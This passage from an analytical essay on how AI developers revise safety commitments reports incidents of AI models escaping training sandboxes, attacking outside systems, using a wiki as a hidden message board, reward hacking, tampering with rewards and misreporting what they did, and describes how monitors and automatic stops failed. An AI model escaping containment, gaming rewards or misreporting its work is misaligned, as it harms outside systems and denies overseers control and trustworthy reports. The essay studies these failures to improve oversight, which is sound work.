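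The difference is large, and it is more encouraging because Astra is the more capable hacker of the two. But OpenAI does not say how many cases it ran. If it ran 30, then by the rule of three Astra's true failure rate on the same test could still be as high as about 10%. OpenAI also built the test from a failure it had already studied, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of failure. Anthropic had learned from its blackmail test that a model can improve on a familiar scenario without improving as much elsewhere.

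Whatever Astra had learned did not reliably carry over to its successor. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that on 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception. This is a better example of correction working as intended than the August pause, because OpenAI found the problem in internal tests and acted before customers had the model.

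### The September lapse

On 20 September, OpenAI asked a research model to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. The model's training sandbox should have kept it off the live internet, but the model found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's incident report, which says the safety case for this work had assumed that the model could not reach the internet "and that monitoring would detect attempts that succeeded".

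The assumption about the internet was false, and the one about monitoring was only partly true. OpenAI's monitor flagged the run within 15 minutes, and a staff member was looking at it three minutes later. An automatic stop should then have ended the run, but it failed, and staff were unsure whether to step in. Someone stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, OpenAI missed its deadline by about two hours.

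When OpenAI searched its logs, it found other internet requests that the monitor had underrated. Some had reached an outside service and received a reply that the service had closed. The monitor sometimes treated the lack of useful information in a reply as evidence that the model had failed to reach the internet. Dillon and Tinsley found the same mistake in people, who judged near misses by their harmless results. A separate detector could have helped, but OpenAI had configured it to exclude this environment.

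Detection had improved since the summer. OpenAI took about eight weeks to respond fully to what a team had seen in May, but only minutes to start reviewing the September run. The weak point was stopping the run, and OpenAI knew this, because in August it had named fully autonomous shutdown as a goal. Less than a month had passed since then, so this looks more like unfinished work than drift, although OpenAI had resumed training before finishing that work.

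OpenAI responded much more broadly than in July, pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It also decided to start a fresh training run rather than resume training the model involved, even though that training had already penalised the behaviour correctly. Before the new run, it plans to verify that it has closed the gap and to test its safeguards further by attacking them. Zinner points out that the company that lost control would still decide when it was safe to restart.

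Because OpenAI had written its assumptions into a safety case, it could quickly tell which one had failed and which had partly held. The summary Zinner quotes doesn't include the assumption that someone could stop the run, although a fuller internal version might. If no one could stop it, even perfect detection would not have contained the model.

### Anthropic's reliance on one layer of defence

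Three of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems happened in a test environment run by another organisation. Someone had left internet access open by mistake, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had none. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In these cases the assumption that the environment was closed was false from the start, and a check before the test would have revealed this.

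Anthropic found the three incidents through an investigation in July, not through routine monitoring. It says that OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted the investigation. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, and Anthropic reported the incidents nine days later, on 30 July. This quick response shows the value of publishing failures. United Airlines' near miss could have helped TWA in the same way in 1974. Before the investigation, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the tests were over, so without OpenAI's disclosure it might have remained unaware of the incidents for much longer.

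Anthropic had been tightening its security and does not seem to have relaxed a stricter rule, so this is hard to describe as drift. In early April, it concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and it later moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work. Anthropic had noticed that more capable models needed stronger containment, but it applied that lesson mostly to its own infrastructure and overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones.

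The fourth incident involved a different assumption, that Claude Mythos 5 would stay within the exercise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had to rely on this because it had deliberately given the model internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol also took two unapproved actions in the institute's tests. According to OpenAI's account of those tests, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, which the institute considers a possible contributing cause.

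Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the sandbox before each evaluation, confirm that every task has a solution, and monitor the model in real time. It also wants them to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". This helps because the old sentence becomes false if somebody misconfigures the sandbox. A model that then reaches the internet may conclude that the internet isn't real, whereas an instruction not to use it still applies.

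After the incidents, Anthropic also searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. It found no case in which a model broke through a properly configured sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources, but it found misconfigurations that models had used. None had led to an attack on an outside system, but Anthropic treated them as faults to fix, which is the right way to treat a near miss. It also paused external hacking tests of unreleased models, and several weeks of higher-risk training, while it added monitors that can block an action before it happens.

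### Anthropic's flawed training environments

Anthropic had found a different problem before any of these incidents became public. Reinforcement learning can reward the behaviour a developer is trying to prevent if the training environment is broken or can't be solved without cheating. OpenAI found the same problem in its own investigation. Cheating and probing of the environment had increased during training that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, and some of it had earned a reward.

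Anthropic had been building tools to find such environments since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it noticed the model's tendency to cheat only late in training. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, and it had learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers. Anthropic returned to an earlier version of the model and changed the environments.

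By the spring, Anthropic's staff were producing environments faster than they could vet them, because people had to judge each one that the automated review flagged. Anthropic also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because a model could learn to hide what it is thinking. An ordinary software fault had therefore put at risk the assumption that written reasoning is a reliable guide to a model's thinking.

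In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the system and the review process, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and pass a new review before Anthropic used it again.

This is the clearest case at Anthropic of correction working as intended, because the company acted on internal evidence and accepted a delay. The correction still came late for models that had already trained in the flawed environments. Anthropic doesn't say how much training those environments had affected, so the 10% could be a serious or minor distortion.

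Under the new process, human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 environments are flawed, and an automated review flags 90 of them along with 90 sound ones. If reviewers wrongly dismiss a third of the correct flags, 30 flawed environments stay in training because of the reviewers' mistakes, compared with ten that the automated review missed. Improving the automated review further would help little until the reviewers improved.

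Reviewers who see many false alarms may become too ready to dismiss the next one, which would be a form of drift. The reviewers in this case may also have lacked time or clear criteria. Anthropic doesn't report how many flags they dismissed or why, but it is tightening the criteria for dismissal.

To study the effects of flawed training environments, Anthropic deliberately trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus in 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found to be exploitable. The model became strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to take harmful actions to do so. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack, it was prone to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader.

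Anthropic ran the same hacking simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly. The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the flawed environments caused the change, but weaker evidence about the real incidents, because training only on flawed environments is much more extreme than ordinary training. Anthropic therefore claims only that its failure to remove all such flaws may have contributed to the incidents. It also suspects that its quality control prevented something worse, which is plausible but impossible to confirm from the incidents alone.

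### What departing staff add

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI shortly before publishing an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had led the drafting of its current safety framework and of its safety reports for 12 major launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) gives his main objection to iterative deployment, that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He added that these failures were growing in scale as systems became more capable.

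Robinson also gives some support to the view that success makes people less careful. In an extract in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, he writes that the humility needed now isn't natural for "people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence". He says they start out optimistic that they can solve problems as they arise. He wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports, and says that as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

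OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. The second claim is true, since OpenAI had done both in the previous two months. But Robinson complains that the company waits for failures before strengthening its safeguards, and the August and September pauses both fit that description. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for OpenAI.

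He was in a good position to see how OpenAI prepared its launches, but that doesn't mean he knew why someone allowed a particular test to continue in June. He also acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak out was his own. Hiring the firm gives some reason to check his claims but doesn't make them false. The most useful support for them comes from Joshua Achiam, who was still at OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes him as agreeing that AI hasn't adopted enough safety engineering from other fields. Achiam thinks that practices that worked a year earlier, for the models of that time, no longer prevent serious incidents. His view supports the case for new evidence after a change more than it supports drift.

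Miles Brundage, who had earlier defended OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, now regrets helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He still thinks developers should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way. But he objects to releasing systems with known flaws when this only speeds up the release and doesn't help developers learn faster. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon replied that iterative deployment had been a massive success, and that if further scaling is too dangerous, developers will have learned that from it. Both could be right about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI learned a great deal from it, but could have learned much of the same lesson by stopping the test in June.

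Mowshowitz is also concerned about Anthropic's culture. He thinks Anthropic works harder at safety culture than OpenAI, but says many of its staff seem to believe they will muddle through because they are better at operations than their competitors. This is one outsider's impression from conversations. If it is accurate, a record of fewer serious failures could make such confidence harder to question.

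### What outside investigators could check

Most of the evidence about missed warnings comes from the companies themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the first independent check on OpenAI's account. Two METR staff and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and reasoning. According to Redwood Research, the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. This period began a month after a team at OpenAI first saw forbidden internet access, and the investigation did not examine why staff had failed to act.

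A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report criticised OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as US air accident investigators. METR has also called for deeper inquiries. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would try to determine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings sooner.

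Outsiders also depend on companies to disclose incidents. In June, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as another unauthorised message board. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that an administrator was already deleting their pages by 19 June. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI kept the case to itself while dealing with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that the incident was misalignment and is working on rules for disclosing such cases. If it had published this one sooner, other developers could have checked their own agents for the same behaviour.

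METR's access at Anthropic has improved since the summer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much broader access for a METR team. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff can publish assessments of incidents and safety practices without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

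METR staff saw extensive private data for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. They agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR thought the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration, and that redactions limited how precisely METR could describe it.

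Delays matter more than they used to because Anthropic's models appear to be improving faster. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If the estimate is right and the pace held, the models improved as much in the 16 weeks between 15 July and METR's report as they would previously have done in about 30 weeks. This work was separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out, so it doesn't show how well Anthropic responded to them.

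## Whether revisions make safety commitments stricter or looser

METR and Anthropic disagreed in November about whether Anthropic's models had reached an early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic writes such thresholds itself, and had reworded one of them in the report METR was reviewing. A developer that revises its safety assumptions can usually revise its safety rules too, and may make them looser.

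The reason for a change matters as much as its direction. A developer can drop a filter at little risk if it finds that the filter blocks harmless questions and has never stopped an attack, even when testers tried hard to get past it. If the developer drops the filter because a rival has none, it does so without having learned anything about how dangerous its own system is.

### OpenAI's clause about rival developers

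The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes some commitments stricter and others looser. OpenAI explained that it had so far been confident its models were safe to release because their capabilities were limited, but that they would soon be capable enough to create a real risk of severe harm. It therefore added a Safeguards Report, in which staff describe how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. This addition is a good example of a developer tightening its rules because it expects a safety assumption to stop holding.

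The same revision also removed two risks from close tracking. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). It moved long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, into a category for further research, saying that it did not yet understand this threat well enough to track it. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Closer tracking might not have prevented the attack, but poor understanding of a threat is a weak reason to give it less attention.

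A further clause allows OpenAI to loosen the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to changes in the wider field.

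The clause makes some sense for misuse. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack, and OpenAI's filters turn them all away. If a rival then releases an equally capable model without filters and 95 of them use it instead, OpenAI's filters prevent only five attacks but inconvenience honest users just as much. But the argument fails for a model that does harm by itself. Even if a rival's agents break into a hospital's computers, OpenAI's agents can still break into a bank's, so safeguards on OpenAI's agents are as useful as before. The clause doesn't distinguish between these cases, although the condition about overall risk should protect most safeguards against harm by the model itself.

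OpenAI would decide for itself what counts as a meaningful increase in risk. A small increase is also easier to accept once a rival has raised the total risk. If every developer adopted this clause, each could stay slightly more careful than the least careful one, and safeguards across the industry could weaken towards that developer's level. In its favour, the framework makes safeguards harder to loosen than to tighten. OpenAI says it will start work on stronger safeguards as soon as a model appears likely to reach a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

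### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 on commitments of the form "if a model can do this, we will have these safeguards". It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

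The pledge always had an exception, which became broader, as Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

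In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, its policy gave capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the promised warning-sign tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The policy's main version history did not mention the dropped promise, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

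Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but turned several stricter measures, including security against theft by foreign states, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months.

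Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but the tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

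Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, it doubted that one company could meet the requirements for the most capable models. RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

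The first of these reasons is about how well anyone can measure the danger, and the others are about what governments and rivals will do. None is evidence that Anthropic's models are safer than the company used to think. An impossible requirement is not obviously a mistake in a policy of this kind, because a pledge to stop if safeguards are inadequate matters most when adequate safeguards can't be achieved.

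Anthropic answers that stopping alone could make the world less safe. According to Williams and Freund, it argues that less responsible developers would take the lead and that it would lose its ability to do safety research. Whether this is right depends on quantities that nobody has measured and that Anthropic's announcement doesn't estimate. Suppose Anthropic's models carry a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and its rivals' models together carry 4%. A pause would remove Anthropic's 0.5%, but it would still increase overall risk if the rivals' risk rose to 5% because they lacked Anthropic's research and example. If the rivals' risk rose to only 4.2%, the pause would reduce overall risk.

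### The critics' answer and Anthropic's defence

Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about the change. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the old pledge would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A pause would also have been a more credible warning to everyone else than a report of unacceptable risk from a company that carries on anyway.

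Critics also say that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was, so readers may trust its new promises less. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and could now weaken them without adding any transparency in return. If the real obstacle is that no company can act alone, critics argue, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

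Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but he would rather it did so openly now than silently later, especially just before a release. A second post under the same title adds that the policy rests on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time. He also cites another critic, who finds it worrying that a company would justify dropping a pause by saying it doubts it can recognise the capabilities that should trigger one.

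Williams and Freund ended up more favourable to the change. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the exception meant it never strictly had to. They think Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, used the exception and been tempted to understate the risk it was adding, or dropped the pledge and explained why. They prefer the last option. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger enormous costs.

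Their defence is more persuasive about honesty than about caution. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict requirements and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. In principle, the two policies could produce the same safeguards. But people at Anthropic who want to proceed no longer have to show that an exception applies. Instead, those who want stricter safeguards have to show that the conditions for them exist. The burden of proof shifted similarly the night before the Challenger launch, though Anthropic shifted it openly.

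Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change in October in a reply to Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on safety. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei argued that the company needed the flexibility. Amodei also listed costly precautions Anthropic had taken, such as waiting until June to make Mythos-class models generally available. It had the models in February, but by June it had better safeguards against hacking. This shows that a company can hold back a valuable model without a binding pledge, though nobody outside Anthropic could have made it wait.

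### The August 2026 risk rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was the first after the summer's incidents. It raised the company's rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the detailed argument still supported "very low", but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of that argument.

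This is a sensible response to a surprise. The incidents showed that Anthropic's safety checks could miss serious misbehaviour, though not that a catastrophe was likely. A developer whose checks have failed should trust the other results of those checks less, even on unrelated questions.

Anthropic already knew about the underlying tendency. It had reported in an earlier assessment that a model was willing to misbehave to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions of the model had in rare cases hidden what they were doing. The company did not think this significantly raised the risk of seriously harmful actions, and rated the overall risk very low. Three of the four incidents had already happened when Anthropic searched for them in July, so an earlier search could have reduced its confidence sooner.

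The August argument also relies partly on past success, since one of its claims is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, widespread and undetected misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This is reasonable if the models are similar and earlier checks would have found the problem. Anthropic lists four ways its assessment could be wrong. Models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognise tests more often than it thinks. Misalignment that appears only in particular contexts might also be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Mowshowitz accepts the low rating but is unconvinced that Anthropic would notice if its models went badly wrong, because it had overlooked three real intrusions for months.

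A developer can raise a rating without making its rules stricter. Axios reports that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. It did decide not to release Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but this may not have been a precaution, since Mowshowitz points out that the model could be too specialised to sell. Anthropic also narrowed its threshold for new biological weapons to models that could substitute for scarce human experts. Mowshowitz considers such substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring the others.

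### GPT-6.1 Astra and the outside evaluators

OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was the most clearly based on evidence about a system. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

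Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Safety and commercial interest therefore both favored cancelling, as few customers want an agent that oversteps its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI also hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6. The cancellation was a careful decision, but it didn't commit the company to making the same one again. A model that was clearly more useful than its predecessor but slightly less safe would be a harder test of OpenAI's caution.

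OpenAI has promised stricter rules too. In August it said it would extend its framework, and in late September it published guidelines for a safety case that staff should make before training a frontier model. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve the case, and colleagues would write down in advance how it might fail. OpenAI calls such safety cases an aspiration and is still working on a framework to codify them.

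The other commitment that month was to place external evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei proposed this in a September essay about pacing AI development, and OpenAI promised something similar. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations.

Anthropic put its promise into practice in mid-October, after some resistance. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic then created three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow studies and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier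 get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, where it has access similar to an employee's and can publicly question any redaction that Anthropic requires.

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February Risk Report, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, with much better access, METR disagreed with Anthropic again, this time about the early-warning threshold. Most industries don't allow this much scrutiny until a law requires it.

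Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stricter than it is. A bank cannot choose its inspectors, and its regulator can order it to change what it does, whereas Anthropic chose METR, which can publish its findings but cannot stop a release.

The main changes compare as follows.

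| Change | Effect | Reason given | What the reason concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds Safeguards Reports, April 2025 | Stricter | Models will soon be able to do severe harm | Its own systems |
| OpenAI adds the clause about rivals, April 2025 | Looser, if used | A rival's release could raise the overall risk | Competitors |
| Anthropic drops the pledge to pause, February 2026 | Looser | Ambiguous tests, slow governments, requirements one company can't meet | Measurement, politics and competitors |
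| Anthropic raises its risk rating, August 2026 | More cautious assessment | Incidents made it less certain | Its own systems |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More cautious decision | Worse results than its predecessor's | Its own systems |
| Anthropic admits METR, October 2026 | More scrutiny | Outsiders should be able to assess the risks | Trust in developers |

In these few prominent cases, evidence about systems led to more caution and arguments about competitors led to less. But competition can also strengthen safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar. After OpenAI cancelled its model, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic could hold back its own next large models until a competitor caught up.

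### Fixed rules and rules a developer can rewrite

A fixed rule may become too loose, as well as too strict, when the reason for it no longer holds. For example, OpenAI once promised to repeat its tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. By April 2025, it was reporting that new reasoning methods could improve capabilities with less additional training than before. A developer that measured only the computing power used in training could then follow its rule exactly and still miss a dangerous improvement.

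A rule that the developer can rewrite has the opposite weakness, because the developer will most want to rewrite it when it is about to cause a delay. Mowshowitz no longer takes the companies' thresholds literally. He expects a company to change or get around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act anyway if a model is obviously dangerous but stays below it. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly made good decisions about releases so far, but would still like them to honour a threshold even when they think the case shouldn't count.

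A made-up example shows why. Suppose ten models cross a threshold, eight of them harmless and two dangerous. A developer that always follows its rule delays all ten. A developer that judges each case on its merits, under pressure to release, might avoid seven unnecessary delays but also release one of the dangerous models. Its record will look better than that, because seven of its eight exceptions were correct. If the dangerous model happens to do no harm for a year, all eight will seem correct, and the developer will be more confident about making the next exception.

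Even so, a ban on loosening commitments would be a mistake. As Mowshowitz says, if a company could never relax a rule, it would have to avoid writing strict ones. Very burdensome rules also discourage honest measurement, as Williams and Freund noted about the old pledge. People who expect a positive test result to stop their project for six months may look harder for faults in the test.

Some strict rules depend on standards that have not yet been written. OpenAI's framework says that if a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. As of April 2025, it had not specified them, but it expected to update the framework before it had such a model. OpenAI could therefore end a required halt by writing the missing standard itself, just when the halt was hurting it most. Anthropic's original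 promise to define each level before reaching the one below was meant to prevent this problem, so the promise's quiet disappearance is more serious than it might seem.

### Notice, approval and evidence

The simplest remedy is to require notice before a looser rule takes effect. If a developer had to announce the change 60 days ahead, any model it released in the meantime would fall under the old rule. This would make it harder to rewrite a threshold to suit a particular release. Even a short notice period would matter, since OpenAI had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for the month after GPT-6 Astra. Stricter rules should be exempt, so that a developer that finds a hole in its sandbox can close it immediately. The notice should also list every promise that the new version drops, so that readers don't have to search for them in a marked-up copy.

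Notice gives outsiders time to object to a change but no power to prevent it. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic's board should approve the deployment of models above a certain capability. Version 3.0 already requires approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, when a decision to proceed relies partly on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other developers. This requirement is useful because arguments about competitors are the easiest to exaggerate. But a board shares the company's interest in releasing products. The trust could also have requested an outside review of the August report, and Mowshowitz criticises it for not doing so.

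Approval from outside the company would be stronger, but nobody is yet well placed to give it. METR has the expertise but lacks the authority. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, but it would have to show that it could refuse its own founders. In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. Some commentators doubted that the case had legal merit. A court could enforce such an order, but a judge may know little about how to test a model.

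Another proposal is to require equal evidence for loosening and tightening rules. But wrongly loosening a rule may cause irreversible harm, while a developer that wrongly tightens one loses time and can reverse the decision. Mowshowitz wants a much higher bar for loosening, especially when a release is pending. With that approach, precautions could accumulate because each is easy to add and hard to remove.

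A better arrangement would let a developer tighten a rule temporarily on suspicion but require good evidence for any permanent change. The absence of accidents would not be enough to loosen a rule permanently. A filter that had stopped nothing during months of determined attacks could be removed. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge would not meet the standard, because its reasons were not about the safety of its models. Anthropic could still have dropped the pledge, but it would have had to declare openly that it was accepting more risk because of what others were doing. Its Risk Reports are a good place for this, because Anthropic can use them to say that the industry's overall risk is too high even when it decides to proceed.

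Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major launches, argues that people need to look past particular rules to the companies' culture. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, replies that rules and laws also matter, but agrees that people determined to get around a rule will find a way. A notice period would not stop a company from choosing its tests so that no model ever seems to reach the threshold.

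## Which changes should trigger a revision, and how to detect them

A developer can release a new model, double an agent's running time and connect the agent to a payment system in the same month. Rechecking every safety assumption after each change would leave little time for other work, but without any rechecks the developer would learn that an assumption no longer held only after a failure. So it needs to work out in advance which changes undermine which assumptions, and what to do when such a change occurs. Military planners, chemical engineers and aviation regulators already have procedures for this.

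### How Assumption-Based Planning works

Dewar's method begins with a list of the assumptions behind a plan, including the unwritten ones. A planner can find many of these by asking why anyone would take each action in the plan. For example, a developer who leaves a test unmonitored might be assuming that nothing can get out of the sandbox. Sentences containing "will" or "must", such as "the agent will stop at the approval prompt", are also worth checking.

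Next, the team identifies which load-bearing assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them false during the life of the plan. Asking whether a failure is plausible avoids an argument about probabilities that nobody can support. For each vulnerable assumption, the team then chooses signposts, which are observations that would show the assumption is failing. It also plans shaping actions to make the assumption more likely to hold and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

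Suppose a developer assumes that its staff can stop any training run within 30 minutes of an alert. A good signpost would be an unannounced drill in which stopping the run takes more than 20 minutes. Training more on-call staff would be a shaping action, and a switch that ends the run automatically if nobody responds would be a hedge. In September 2026, such a switch failed at OpenAI, and a drill might have revealed the fault beforehand.

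A team using this method may still miss some assumptions. People who share an assumption are unlikely to notice it, so someone from another team should help make the list. A signpost is also useless if it appears too late to act on.

### How a safety case states its assumptions

A developer can record the results of this work in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into its objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds, including its assumptions. The system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing, so the burden of proof is on the developer.

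In one outline of a safety case, the developer argues that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. Testing shows only what the model can do today, so the case allows for a year of expected progress in prompting and in the software around the model, and for further training that uses about 10% as much computing power as the original training. Once the model has passed these limits, the developer must prepare a new case.

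This buffer is useful because people can use it to know when the argument expires. But a year of expected progress is a forecast, and if progress is twice as fast, the buffer will run out in six months. The developer should therefore write down the level of ability it expects after a year and treat reaching that level as the signpost.

OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new laws, commits it to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable. The justification must include "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". These conditions could serve as signposts if they are specific enough. For example, "the model completes any of these five tasks without help" would work, but "the model becomes more capable" would be too vague.

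### Keeping a safety case up to date

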